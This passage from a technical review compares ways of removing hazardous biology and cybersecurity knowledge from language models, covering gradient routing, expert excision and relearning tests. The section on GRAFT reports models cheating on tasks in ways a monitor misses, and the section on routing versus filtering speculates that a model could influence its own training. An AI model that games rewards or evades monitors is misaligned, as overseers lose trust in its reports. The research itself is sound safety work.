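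None of the nine baselines was designed for mixture-of-experts models. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *GRIP* that ordinary unlearning tends to cause the rerouting in these models that SEUF tries to prevent. Methods that account for routing, such as SEUF, might have been stronger competitors. Another such method, by Xie and colleagues, unlearns only in the experts that hazardous text uses unusually often and gives extra weight to general text that passes through them. On WMDP, it preserved general ability 9% better than its strongest rival while forgetting about as much.

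On base models, REX performs about as well as the best conventional methods. It has a clearer advantage under further finetuning, where less of the knowledge returns.

### How much the cut itself removes

The headline figure for REX is a drop of 48.4 points on WMDP biology in Qwen3.5. It comes from comparing two versions of the final model, one with the copies and one without, after both have been through the cleanup. The scores at each stage show that the cut accounts for much less:

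| Qwen3.5 | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| After router training, copies in place | 81.8% | 80.4% |
| Excision alone | 62.9% | 78.6% |
| Cleanup alone, on the original model | 41.6% | 81.8% |
| Excision and cleanup | 32.4% | 77.2% |
| Excision and cleanup, copies added back | 80.8% | 80.1% |

The cut lowered the score by 18.9 points. Guessing gives 25%, so the original model scored 58.2 points above chance and the cut model scored 37.9 points above it. About two-thirds of the measurable knowledge was still available without the copies. The same cleanup on the original model, with no copies and no cut, left it only 16.6 points above chance. Moving and cutting the experts before the cleanup lowered the final score by another 9.2 points.

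Excision alone did even less in the other biology experiments, lowering the score by 15.1 points in Intern-S2 and 6.0 in Gemma 4. In cybersecurity, it lowered the score by 14.4 points in Qwen3.5, 12.8 in Intern-S2 and 1.5 in Gemma 4. In all six cases, cleanup alone gave a lower WMDP score than excision alone.

This suggests that much of the knowledge was always partly outside the copied experts. REX copies eight experts per layer, while Zhou and colleagues found that the neurons specific to a field were mostly spread over about 35. The weakened original experts also stay in the model, as do the attention heads and shared experts, which the router training never changes.

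When the copies are put back, the score returns to 80.8%, and Jin and colleagues conclude that the copies store the knowledge. The copies clearly contribute to the recovery, but there may be another reason for it. The cleanup changed only three layers, so most of the knowledge in the other 37 was probably intact but unusable, because the vectors from layer 9 were scrambled. The restored copies let hazardous text bypass the scrambled experts, and later layers may then receive vectors they can use. Some of the 48.4 points would then come from knowledge that was already in the rest of the model. Restoring the copies only in layers 7 to 9 would help distinguish the two explanations.

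Results from Intern-S2 also show that the copies depend on the rest of the model and don't hold the subject by themselves. The version with copies scored 79.4% on WMDP biology before the cleanup, but 61.9% when the same copies were put back afterward, even though only the weights outside them had changed.

The cleanup reaches a lower score after the cut than on the original model, possibly because hazardous and general knowledge overlap less by then. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested the effect of such overlap by training six models on Wikipedia, using SGTM for between 0% and 100% of the training steps. They left the biology branch in place and applied ordinary unlearning methods to the whole network. For the same amount of forgetting, one of these methods, RMU, did about a quarter as much damage to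 retained knowledge in the best-separated models as in the model trained without SGTM.

REX does not show the same benefit. In biology, the cleanup lowered MMLU scores by 1.3 to 3.4 points in the three cut models, compared with 0.5 to 2.1 points in the original models. The comparison is rough because the cut models ended with lower WMDP scores, and MMLU includes biology questions that the cleanup would probably affect. The lower final WMDP scores may simply reflect that the cut had already removed part of the knowledge.

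### Random experts and the routing losses

Deleting experts might lower a test score just by damaging the model. To check this, Jin and colleagues took Intern-S2 after the router training for biology, kept the copies, and deleted eight randomly chosen original experts from each layer. They repeated this five times. The average WMDP score was 78.9%, almost the same as the 79.4% before any deletion. Deleting the copies instead lowered it to 64.3%. The MMLU score was about 82% either way.

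So the choice of experts matters. But the copies receive most of the routing weight on hazardous text, whereas eight random experts out of 256 probably receive very little. Jin and colleagues do not report the more demanding comparison of deleting the eight source experts from the original model, which would show how much the copying and training add beyond choosing the right experts.

They also tested which parts of the training matter, again on biology in Intern-S2. All versions use the rule about which weights may change, and the scores are from before the cleanup:

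| Version | WMDP with copies | WMDP after the cut | Removed by the cut | MMLU after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full REX | 79.4% | 64.3% | 15.1 points | 82.3% |
| Copies allowed on general text | 80.7% | 65.9% | 14.8 points | 82.2% |
| No mass or rank loss | 84.0% | 70.2% | 13.8 points | 83.6% |
| Neither addition | 84.2% | 68.4% | 15.8 points | 83.3% |

Jin and colleagues emphasise the score after the cut, which is lowest for full REX and 5.9 points higher without the routing losses. But the routing losses also lower the score before the copies are removed, by 4.6 points, so they mostly weaken the knowledge everywhere rather than concentrate it in the removable part. The cut lowers the score by about 14 to 16 points in every version, and by the most in the simplest one. Each version was trained only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

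## When the unwanted data are only partly labelled

SGTM, GRAM and REX all need someone to sort hazardous text from the rest. For huge pretraining datasets, that usually means using a classifier that takes little compute to run, which misses some hazardous text and flags some harmless text. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that catches 98% of the hazardous material, but only 44% of what it flags is hazardous. Filtering with it removes more than 8% of the training data.

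A model trained on filtered data still learns from everything the filter misses, and small amounts can matter. Rathi and Radford (2026) recall in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from English documents that occasionally contained a French phrase. A filter that judges whole documents would keep most such phrases.

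Gradient routing needs labels too, and Cloud and colleagues ask why one wouldn't just use those labels to filter. Their answer is absorption, the tendency of unlabelled forget data to be learned in the branch that already specialises in it. Nardo's *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* (2025) gives approximate figures for their experiment on removing trees and forests from children's stories. With half of the forest stories labelled, loss on forest stories rose by about 0.5 with routing and 0.3 with filtering. With a quarter labelled, it rose by about 0.25 and 0.15.

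### How a branch absorbs unlabelled text

Suppose a network learns from English and Spanish stories, and only some of the Spanish stories have labels. The labelled Spanish stories can change only the branch, so the branch develops neurons that respond to Spanish. An unlabelled Spanish story runs through the whole network and may change any weight, but two effects limit how much the retained weights learn from it.

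One reason is that the branch already helps predict the story's words, which leaves less error to correct. If the network gives the right word a probability p, the training signal that pushes up that word's logit has strength 1 − p. In a made-up example where p is 0.05 without the branch and 0.60 with it, the signal falls from 0.95 to 0.40.

The other is that active neurons learn faster. A neuron with output a and output weight v contributes a × v to the logit. One training step changes v in proportion to a, so it changes the contribution in proportion to a². Suppose that on Spanish text each branch neuron has an output of 0.9 and each retained neuron 0.1. The branch neuron's contribution then grows 81 times as fast. In a block with 64 branch neurons and 1,984 retained ones, the branch would supply

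(64 × 0.81) / (64 × 0.81 + 1,984 × 0.01) = 72%

of the improvement. Once the branch has corrected most of the error, the retained neurons have little left to learn. The next Spanish story then leaves even less error, so the effect builds on itself. Real optimisers rescale these steps, so the 72% is only an illustration. It does show why absorption is incomplete, since the retained neurons learn slowly but there are many of them.

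Ward and colleagues call the first effect inoculation and reserve "absorption" for the second. Other researchers generally use "absorption" for the overall result.

Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption by measuring gradients. They took a bilingual model trained with SGTM on fully labelled data and gave it test stories in both languages, without masking anything. For each story, they divided the size of the gradient by the size of the weights, separately for the branch and the retained weights, to make the two groups comparable despite their different sizes.

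Spanish stories produced larger relative gradients in the branch than in the retained weights, and English stories did the opposite. The branch also received much larger gradients from Spanish than from English, but the retained weights received only slightly larger gradients from English than from Spanish.

This last result is hard to reconcile with strong absorption. If Spanish stories change the retained weights almost as much as English ones do, those weights should learn a lot of Spanish, but the loss measurements suggest that they learn very little. Shilov and colleagues think the direction of the gradients probably matters as well as their size. Ward and colleagues found no strong separation of gradients in exploratory experiments with reinforcement learning, and Roland and colleagues propose absorption as a hypothesis but have not tested it directly. The evidence that routing works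 when labels are missing is stronger than the evidence that absorption is the reason.

### Removing Spanish from a bilingual model

The most controlled test of missing labels is Shilov and colleagues' bilingual experiment. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on 466 million tokens of children's stories in English and 718 million tokens of the same stories translated into Spanish by another language model. The Spanish stories were the data to be forgotten. The branch had one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP neurons in each block. The token embeddings could learn from both languages, because many Spanish tokens never appear in the English stories.

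The researchers knew the language of every story, so they could choose how many labels to hide. SGTM let the unlabelled Spanish stories change any weight, as it does with all unlabelled text. The filter removed only the labelled Spanish stories, so the filtered model trained on the unlabelled ones as if they were English.

When the filter missed even a small share of the Spanish stories, the model's loss on Spanish fell quickly, meaning it had learned some of the language. The loss fell much more slowly with SGTM. At every tested rate of missing labels, SGTM removed more Spanish than filtering or the original form of gradient routing. When 1% of the Spanish (about 7 million tokens) was unlabelled, SGTM performed almost as well as a perfect filter.

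SGTM was worse at English, though. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, its final English loss was about what the filtered model had reached 80% of the way through training. A generally weaker model would also be worse at Spanish, so Shilov and colleagues compared the two at equal English loss and found that SGTM still had the higher Spanish loss.

They also simulated classifiers that wrongly label some English stories as Spanish. Filtering discards these stories, while SGTM lets them change only the branch, which it later deletes. SGTM removed more of the model's Spanish ability than filtering did unless the classifier caught every Spanish story, and its advantage was greatest when the classifier caught 40–80% of them. For most combinations of errors, SGTM left the model worse at English than filtering did, but the gap shrank as the classifier got worse.

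### Measuring leakage

Leakage measures how much of the unlabelled forget data ends up in the weights that remain after the cut. Shilov and colleagues define it as

leakage = (Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to reach the same Spanish loss) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens in SGTM's training data)

To get the numerator, they trained a series of ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish, then found the amount of Spanish that gave the same loss as the SGTM model after the cut.

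In their example, 20% of the Spanish tokens, or 144 million, were unlabelled. After the cut, the SGTM model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Its leakage was therefore 965,000 / 144,000,000, or about 0.7%. Filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from every token that the filter misses. To match SGTM, a filter would have to catch about 99.87% of the 718 million Spanish tokens, missing only 965,000.

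Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. In the largest model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. Leakage fell even though the branch stayed at 64 neurons per block, which reduced its share of the MLP neurons from 12.5% to 3.1%. The larger models also trained on more text, so the experiment does not separate the effect of size from the effect of data.

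If the leakage trend continues, routing would become more attractive for larger models. Filtering may become less attractive. Shilov and colleagues point to research on deliberately poisoned training data, in which the number of bad documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. Larger models would then need more accurate filters, because they train on far more text. But the leakage trend covers only an eightfold range of model sizes, and even the largest model is tiny.

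The 0.7% figure may also be too low, because Shilov and colleagues measured leakage without the recalibration they used for their main results. Part of the loss on Spanish may reflect suppression. Their recalibrated results confirm that SGTM leaks less than a filter, but not that it leaks 150 times less.

### GRAM with half of the labels missing

Roland and colleagues ran a similar test on dual-use text, using models with 400 million parameters and hiding the labels on half of the training data. On unlabelled text, GRAM kept the core and all four modules active and trained them all. Filtering and LoRA adapters treated unlabelled text as general text, so the base model learned from half of the virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp text.

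With every module removed, GRAM had a compute ratio of 0.60 on the four domains, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA adapters. Its ratio on general text was 0.96, slightly lower than filtering's 0.99.

To get good results, Roland and colleagues had to shrink each module from 10% of the size of an ordinary model's MLP to 1.25%. They don't explain why, but one likely reason is that the modules were active on half of all general text, so large modules would have learned a lot of general knowledge that the cut then removed. They tested the model only with all modules off, so the results don't show how well such small modules would work for users allowed to switch them on.

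### When the label is a monitor's verdict

In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own training data, so nobody can label the data in advance. The labels come from an automatic monitor, which may recognise some kinds of cheating and consistently miss others.

Ward and colleagues published the method behind their cheating experiments in October 2026 and call it GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning). It adds two equal-sized groups of neurons to the frozen model, one as a permanent adapter and the other as a removable one. Each attempt changes both adapters unless the monitor flags it, in which case it changes only the removable one. The monitor's verdict never changes the reward.

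A flagged attempt changes only one adapter, so without an adjustment it would have about half the usual effect on the model. The model would learn detectable cheating more slowly, and the monitor would therefore act as a mild penalty. To prevent this, GRAFT doubles the effect of flagged attempts on the removable adapter.

A second adjustment protects the permanent adapter, which learns only from honest attempts. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and the training algorithm reinforces those that earn more than the average reward. Suppose two flagged attempts each earn 1, and two honest ones earn 1 and 0. The average is 0.75, so the honest attempts score +0.25 and −0.75, and the permanent adapter would mostly learn what to avoid. GRAFT leaves flagged attempts out of the average, which lowers it to 0.5 in this example and gives the honest attempts scores of +0.5 and −0.5.

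Ward and colleagues use the term anchor training for the separate task with no way to cheat. Only this task prepares the model to work without the removable adapter. It made little difference to Qwen3-8B, the 8-billion-parameter model in the number puzzles, which solved 79.2% of the puzzles with anchor training and 77.8% without it. But when a 135-million-parameter model was tested on six simpler tasks, performance without anchor training fell almost to zero on two of them and below its starting level on a third.

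Qwen3-8B cheated in 4.7% of its attempts before this training. It cheated in 1.6% after GRAFT and the cut, about 26% after training with a penalty, and 22% after training with the same adapters but no routing. The monitor could not detect the cheating that remained under the penalty, so a developer who relied on it might have thought the penalised model was honest. The model trained without routing solved about as many puzzles as the one trained with GRAFT.

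GRAFT's low rate of cheating may not have been due to absorption. During GRAFT training, the model earned full reward from the kind of cheating the monitor could detect, so it gained little by trying other kinds, and they never became common. The permanent adapter therefore had few undetected examples to learn from. Another method worked as well as GRAFT in a version of the task where only half of the puzzles allowed cheating. This method told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, then left out that instruction afterwards.

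The experiment on recorded coding sessions is better evidence for absorption, because the training data were fixed, so undetected cheating could not become rarer. Half of the sessions contained cheating, and only a fifth of those were labelled. When prompted to cheat, the model trained without routing did so on about 80% of tasks, while the cut model never did. GRAFT also did better than a method that trains the removable adapter first and then freezes it, so inoculation by a fixed adapter is probably not the full explanation.

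A model trained on perfectly filtered sessions still cheated on about 30% of tasks when told to. The cut model therefore did not behave like one that had never seen cheating, and Ward and colleagues note that ignoring such an instruction may not be desirable. Without the instruction, cheating rates were low for most methods, and the model trained without routing solved more tasks than GRAFT. These results come from only one training run per method and 99 test tasks.

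The shape of the adapters may matter more when labels are missing. Ward and colleagues found that LoRA adapters separated the behaviours less well than small MLPs. Two LoRA adapters on the same weight matrix W make the layer compute

(W + Δ₁ + Δ₂)x

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are their corrections. If each correction could be any matrix, its gradient would be the same for both, so an unflagged attempt would change them equally, whatever either had learned before. LoRA restricts the corrections, but Ward and colleagues expect a weaker form of the problem to remain. Separate MLPs have their own neurons, which can respond to different things. Roland and colleagues found little difference between adapters and small MLPs, but their labels were complete.

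### Errors that follow a pattern

Most of these tests hid labels at random, so the unlabelled examples looked just like the labelled ones. A real classifier is more likely to miss a particular kind of text. One trained on virology papers, for example, might miss laboratory notes or forum posts. A branch can absorb these only if it responds to them much as it does to the papers.

The Wikipedia experiment is a partial exception, because most of the unlabelled biology was in articles on other subjects, such as medicine. SGTM removed slightly more biology than either filter, so the branch may have absorbed some of this unlabelled text. In a much smaller test, Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to reach one kind of square in a grid and avoid another. The agent could tell where its supervisor could check which kind it had reached, so it could have behaved well only in those places. Routing still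 separated the two behaviours when only 1% of the training data had labels.

Ward and colleagues found that, in the six simple tasks, GRAFT prevented kinds of cheating that the monitor could not recognise. When they swapped the detectable and undetectable kinds, it still worked in two tasks, but in an addition task the model cheated about 60% of the time. It was less of a problem when the monitor missed cases at random. Even when the monitor flagged only a tenth of the cheating it could recognise, GRAFT often reduced cheating considerably, though the model often did worse at the task itself than when trained with a penalty instead.

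They also tested whether the removable adapter had learned a general tendency to cheat. With the adapter in place, Qwen3-8B cheated in about 40% of its attempts at a new coding task, mostly in a way the original puzzles did not allow. Removing the adapter lowered the rate to about 10%, close to the original model's 11.5%. But when they changed the format of the prompts, the tendency carried over in only one of five cases. The branch can learn behaviour broader than the labelled examples, but this may not include everything the monitor or classifier misses.

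Labelling errors that follow a pattern are also a problem for filtering. But if the branch absorbs none of the unwanted text that the labels missed, routing loses its advantage over filtering and still has lower general performance.

### Whether routing beats filtering

Nardo's post argues that once dangerous facts are in the branch, the model won't store them again elsewhere, because training favours the easiest route to a good prediction. Nardo adds that this works only if the branch is large enough to hold them. The experiments so far give little sign that size is a problem. SGTM's leakage fell while the branch's share of the model shrank, and GRAM needed smaller modules when labels were missing. But children's Spanish is a much smaller body of knowledge than virology in a leading model, so size could still matter there.

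A commenter called "the gears to ascension" saw this argument as the main point of disagreement. Gradients from unlabelled text flow back through the branch into earlier layers, and could train those layers to do much of what the branch does. The commenter gave a 63% probability that the network would still learn the unwanted behaviour, by at least 0.2 more in log-probability than with filtering.

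The bilingual results, which came out three months later, count against this prediction, because SGTM's loss on Spanish was higher than filtering's whenever labels were missing. But earlier layers could still contain useful features that affect the loss only after finetuning. The commenter suggested blocking gradients from passing back through the branch. That would prevent those gradients from creating such features, but earlier layers could then no longer learn to produce the features the branch needs, which would probably make the full model worse.

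Sanderson, another commenter, expected leading companies to choose whichever method gives the better general model, which would favour filtering. Sanderson thought the main benefit of routing was that it is feasible more often, because incomplete labels are much easier to get than complete ones. Later results fit this view fairly well. When many labels were missing, routing removed the capability clearly better than filtering did, but it usually made general performance somewhat worse.

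Nardo also proposes adding standard marker strings to dangerous documents, so that developers can recognise and route them. A commenter under *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* replied that a model might learn to recognise the markers too. A model acting to influence its own training could then identify which text would change the branch and adjust its behaviour. This is speculation about a much more capable model than any in these experiments.

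Filtering may also have room to improve. Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web text, using a classifier to label every token. In one version, training ignores the model's predictions of medical tokens. In the other, it also replaces those tokens with a placeholder. The first version amounts to gradient routing without a branch, because medical tokens stay visible as context but no weights are trained to predict them.

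For the same loss on medical text, token filtering harmed performance on biology less than document filtering did. In the largest model, replacing medical tokens reduced performance on medical text to that of an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute, while document filtering reduced it only to that of a model trained with about 1/30.

Rathi and Radford also found that poor classifiers made filtering less effective, but that lowering the threshold for calling a token medical recovered much of the effect. A lower threshold catches more medical text but also discards more harmless text, and they found that this can still work well given enough training compute. A developer with plenty of compute and harmless text might therefore prefer an aggressive filter to routing. Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM only with filters that drop whole stories or articles, so their results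 do not show whether SGTM would also beat a token filter with equally unreliable labels.

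## How much returns under further training

Most of the results so far describe a model straight after the cut, when removal and suppression can look the same. To help distinguish them, researchers use relearning tests, in which they train the cut model further and measure how much of the capability returns and how fast. Quick recovery suggests that the cut only suppressed the capability. If the cut model needs about as much training to regain the capability as a model that never saw the forget data needs to learn it, the cut probably removed it.

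The difference matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone who downloads them can train the model on whatever text they have.

### How a relearning test works

The best-known version of the test is from Deeb and Roger (2024), *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They retrained a model on some of the facts it had supposedly unlearned, then asked it about the others. They chose facts that could not be inferred from one another, so the retraining could not teach the model the test answers. For facts learned in pretraining, retraining still recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning. Guo and colleagues used the same design in their test with athletes.

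The facts in a subject like virology are related to each other, so tests on whole subjects rely on comparison with a filtered model that gets the same finetuning. Only recovery beyond the filtered model's improvement is evidence of hidden knowledge.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters, then finetuned the models on that kind of text. The models remained substantially resistant to this finetuning for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, over ten times longer than models protected by existing post-training methods. But Roland and colleagues expect even filtered models to recover part of a capability if an attacker has much more text or compute than their test allows.

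Slow recovery is harder to interpret than fast recovery. A weak attack may fail to bring out knowledge that a stronger one would, and a badly damaged model may learn everything slowly, including the forget data. A good test therefore also checks the model's general ability.

### Why the tests cannot be ranked together

The main tests of removable branches differ in almost every respect:

| Method tested | Finetuning text | Amount | Result reported |
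|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM | Half biology, half other Wikipedia articles | As much as the model needs to match the unfiltered model on biology | Number of steps |
| GRAM | One removed subject | 512 passages, repeated until the loss on other passages stops improving | Best compute ratio |
| NULLs | Part of the Harry Potter books | A series of finetuning steps | Loss on another part of the books |
| REX | General instructions, without the life-science material | 250 million tokens | WMDP score at the end |

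Amounts of further training are hard to compare between tests, even when the tests use similar text. One step of the SGTM test contains 260,000 tokens of biology, so GRAM's whole sample for a subject, about 524,000 tokens, would last for two steps. Roland and colleagues let a model go over the sample up to 200 times, but each repetition helps less with new passages. Their test resembles an attack by someone with a few dozen papers, while the SGTM test resembles an attack by someone with a large library.

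The stopping rule and the learning rate also affect how much returns. Roland and colleagues finetune at a quarter of the highest learning rate used in pretraining and keep the model version with the lowest loss, which favours the attacker. Jin and colleagues finetune every model at the same low rate for the same number of tokens. They want to imitate the ordinary training that turns a base model into an assistant, so they do not look for the rate that recovers as much hazardous knowledge as possible.

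If a model regains its knowledge of biology while training on text that contains no biology, it must have had the knowledge already, so the REX test is good at detecting knowledge that was suppressed rather than removed. But the test leaves out biology papers, and a model that passes it may still relearn quickly from them.

How much of the capability returns after RMU depends on the test. In the Wikipedia experiment, the RMU model was back at the unfiltered model's level after training on 13 million tokens of biology. In the REX test, training on 250 million tokens of general instructions brought Qwen3.5 to within 5 points of its original WMDP biology score, but Gemma 4 was still 18 points short. It makes sense to compare methods within one of these tests, but not to combine a number of steps from one with a score from another.

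### Relearning biology after SGTM

Shilov and colleagues took the Wikipedia models described earlier, with biology removed, and finetuned all their weights. They counted the steps each model needed to predict biology articles as well as the model trained on all of Wikipedia.

| Model | Steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
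| SGTM, branch removed | 350 | 92 million |

SGTM needed seven times as much finetuning as RMU and the same amount as the strict filter. For the first 150 steps, its loss on biology was also higher than the strict filter's. The weak filter differed only slightly from SGTM and the strict filter, and since all the figures are multiples of 25, the difference may be no more than one interval between measurements.

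Wikipedia's biology articles contain about 137 million tokens. The SGTM model needed two-thirds as many tokens of finetuning to catch up with the unfiltered model, so its finetuning was close to teaching the subject from the beginning. RMU needed only about a tenth of the Wikipedia total. However, an attacker may not need to match the unfiltered model, and the number of steps doesn't show how useful a model has become halfway there.

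The SGTM model was also slightly worse at general knowledge than the filtered models, which might have slowed its relearning. To check this, Shilov and colleagues repeated the finetuning on versions of the filtered models from earlier in training, whose general knowledge was about as weak as SGTM's or slightly weaker. SGTM took about as many steps as the weakly filtered model to reach the unfiltered model's level, and it stayed ahead of the strictly filtered model for about the first 100 steps. Its weaker general knowledge therefore does not explain its resistance to relearning.

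In the repeated test, the SGTM model's loss on biology at first fell faster than that of the model trained with the weak filter, and then the two curves came together. Shilov and colleagues think the cut removed some of the biology only superficially, so this part returned first. The rest came back about as slowly as in a model that had never trained on the biology articles.

This is good evidence of removal, but in an easy case, because the model trained with strict SGTM was already poor at biology before the cut. Shilov and colleagues give no relearning results for the looser version of SGTM, whose model was much better at biology before the cut. A developer who wants to serve a model both with and without the branch would need those results.

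### GRAM with a fixed sample of text

Roland and colleagues measure elicited forget performance, which is the compute ratio on a removed subject after finetuning. A low value means the removal is robust. For the children's stories, they finetuned each model for 75 steps on 128 short passages from each removed topic.

The table also gives the share of the gap to the baseline that finetuning closed. For GRAM, the ratio rose from 0.766 to 0.855, so the share is (0.855 − 0.766) / (1 − 0.766), or 38%.

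| | Removed topics, before finetuning | After finetuning | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.77 | 0.86 | 38% |
| Data filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 | 41% |
| LoRA adapters | 0.69 | 0.77 | 27% |
| MaxEnt | 0.84 | 0.98 | 89% |
| DEMix | 0.26 | 0.30 | 6% |

The capability returned by almost the same amount with GRAM and with filtering, and the difference is within the margin of error. Further training undid nearly all of MaxEnt's removal. That share is approximate because the starting ratio has an error of about 0.06, but the final ratio of 0.98 is clearly close to the baseline's.

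Judging robustness from slow recovery also requires checking the model's general ability. DEMix regained the least of any method in the table, but it also did badly on the general stories, so its low recovery mostly reflects a poor model. The adapters have a milder form of the same problem, since their base model was weaker than GRAM's.

The 800-million-parameter models, trained on dual-use text, behaved much the same way. Each finetuning sample was about 1.3% of the text available on that subject. GRAM and the adapters stayed close to filtering after finetuning. MaxEnt had a low ratio on the removed subjects at first, but finetuning reversed most of the effect.

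How well GRAM resists finetuning depends on how much the core learns from the removable subjects. In the story experiments, Roland and colleagues varied the auxiliary spread, the probability that text on those subjects also updates the core. Finetuning raised the ratio on removed topics from 0.69 to 0.78 with a spread of 0, and from 0.89 to 0.97 with a spread of 1. Before finetuning, the model with a spread of 1 still seemed to lack part of the removed topics, but training on a small sample of stories restored almost all of it. The dual-use models had a spread of 0.5, and their core stayed about as hard to retrain as a filtered model.

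Core robustness, the probability that a random module runs during general training, had the opposite effect. Raising it from 0 to 1 lowered the post-finetuning ratio from 0.90 to 0.83, but at 1 the core works poorly without its modules.

Resistance to finetuning seemed to improve with model size. As models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the ratio after finetuning fell from a high value towards the ratio before finetuning. This held for GRAM, the adapters and filtering.

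The fixed sample size explains at least some of this pattern. The smallest model's training data had about 2.4 million tokens on each removable subject, and the attacker's sample of about 524,000 tokens was more than a fifth of that. The largest model's training data had about 250 million tokens per subject, so the same sample was only 0.2%. Relative to what the full model had learned from, the attacker therefore had about a hundred times less text with the largest model than with the smallest. Roland and colleagues say the pattern is to be expected for this reason.

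The results support the claim that half a million tokens restore a smaller share of what a large model would have known than of what a small model would have known. They do not show that a large cut model is harder to teach, because the ratio compares it with a stronger baseline.

### Harry Potter and invented authors

Ghosal and colleagues blocked the Harry Potter mask in their NULLs model and compared that model with the one that had never seen the books. They finetuned both on one part of the books and measured the loss on another part. The loss fell at nearly the same pace in both models.

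Ghosal and colleagues also applied NPO (negative preference optimisation), a post-hoc method that trains a model to treat the forget data as text to avoid, to an ordinary model. Finetuning reversed its effect within 10 steps. The contrast is clear, but they don't give the size of the finetuning set, and the forget data comes from one series of novels, whose vocabulary few other sources share. The test also assumes that the attacker can't switch the blocked mask back on.

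None of this covers the simplest kind of cut, deleting neurons from a model trained in the ordinary way. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) compares unlearning methods, including Pochinkov and Schoots's selective pruning.

They used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors, and tried to make models forget some of the authors. They then finetuned the models on the authors to be kept, the authors to be forgotten, or a mixture. The results below are for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Extraction strength measures roughly what share of an answer the model can complete correctly from the answer's opening words. Utility separately measures how well the model does on everything it should keep.

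| | Utility before finetuning | Extraction strength before | After text on kept authors | After text on forgotten authors | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the forgotten authors | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Selective pruning | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Forget-retain pruning | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| NPO | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
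| RMU | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.74 |

With every method, the model regained some of the forgotten answers under every kind of finetuning. The RMU model regained a lot even from text about other authors, so RMU must have left those answers in the model. The pruned models regained less than the RMU model but more than the model that had never learned about the forgotten authors, so deleting neurons after ordinary training apparently removed some of the information and left the rest elsewhere. Selective pruning held up worse in a 3-billion-parameter model, whose extraction strength rose from 0.19 to 0.44 after finetuning on the mixture.

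Chen and colleagues' own method, forget-retain pruning, deletes individual weights rather than whole neurons, choosing those that matter much more for the forget data than for the retain data. A weight changes during training only if the neuron feeding it is active. If that neuron is active on the forgotten authors but mostly inactive on the others, training on the others will hardly change the weight, so the deletion should last. Chen and colleagues note that this reasoning weakens once the attacker has some of the forgotten text, because that text activates those neurons again.

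The results were similar on the cybersecurity part of WMDP, where a 14-billion-parameter model originally scored 58.3%. RMU lowered the score to 47.9%, but finetuning on retain data raised it to 55.2%. Selective pruning lowered the score only to 51.5%, but it was still 51.3% after finetuning. A stronger version of forget-retain pruning lowered the score to 42.9%, and it also did not recover, but this version lowered the MMLU score by 12 points. These figures cover only finetuning without hazardous text.

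TOFU probably makes unlearning look more durable than it is. It tests unlearning on facts about invented authors, which researchers teach to an already trained model in a short extra round of training. Deeb and Roger warn that unlearning can seem more robust on such facts than on facts learned in pretraining.

Researchers can also look for leftover information without retraining. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained simple classifiers to recognise from a model's internal vectors whether it had memorised a passage. In a small model trained to recite one sentence, the classifier was still 100% accurate after five unlearning methods and after a direct edit to the weights. In another model, they removed the direction that the classifier relied on at one layer, and the model still recited its memorised text almost as well as before. The classifier can therefore detect a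 trace of memorisation that is separate from what the model uses to produce the text, so its accuracy does not show that the sentence would come back under finetuning.

### Two ways to finetune a REX model

REX has the most striking relearning result in this field, and it comes from much larger models than the others. Jin and colleagues report that 250 million tokens of finetuning raised Qwen3.5's WMDP biology score only from 32.4% to 42.8% after REX. After RMU, the score rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original 83.2%.

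But the two models went through different procedures. Jin and colleagues put the removable experts back into the REX model, finetuned it, and cut them out again. This is realistic for a developer, who can finish training the full model before publishing the cut version. Someone who downloads the cut model doesn't have the removed experts and can only finetune what is left.

As one check on their design, Jin and colleagues also finetuned the cut model directly on the same data, and its score rose to 63.0%.

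They measure durability by the share of the original reduction that is still there at the end:

kept share = (original score − score after finetuning) / (original score − score before finetuning)

For the headline result, this is (83.2 − 42.8) / (83.2 − 32.4), or 40.4 / 50.8, which is about 80%. The other cases work out as follows:

| Qwen3.5, WMDP biology | Before finetuning | After finetuning | Kept share |
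|---|---|---|---|
| REX, experts attached during finetuning | 32.4% | 42.8% | 80% |
| REX, cut model finetuned | 32.4% | 63.0% | 40% |
| REX's cleanup alone, with no cut | 41.6% | 78.8% | 11% |
| RMU | 44.1% | 78.3% | 13% |

The second row applies to someone who downloads the model. REX still does clearly better than RMU there, but it keeps half as much of the reduction as in the headline result.

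The kept share can be high even when a method removes very little, so it needs to be read together with the scores. NPO lowered Qwen3.5's biology score only from 83.2% to 76.4%, and the score was 76.0% after finetuning. NPO's kept share is 106%, but the model still had most of its hazardous knowledge.

### What came back in the cut model

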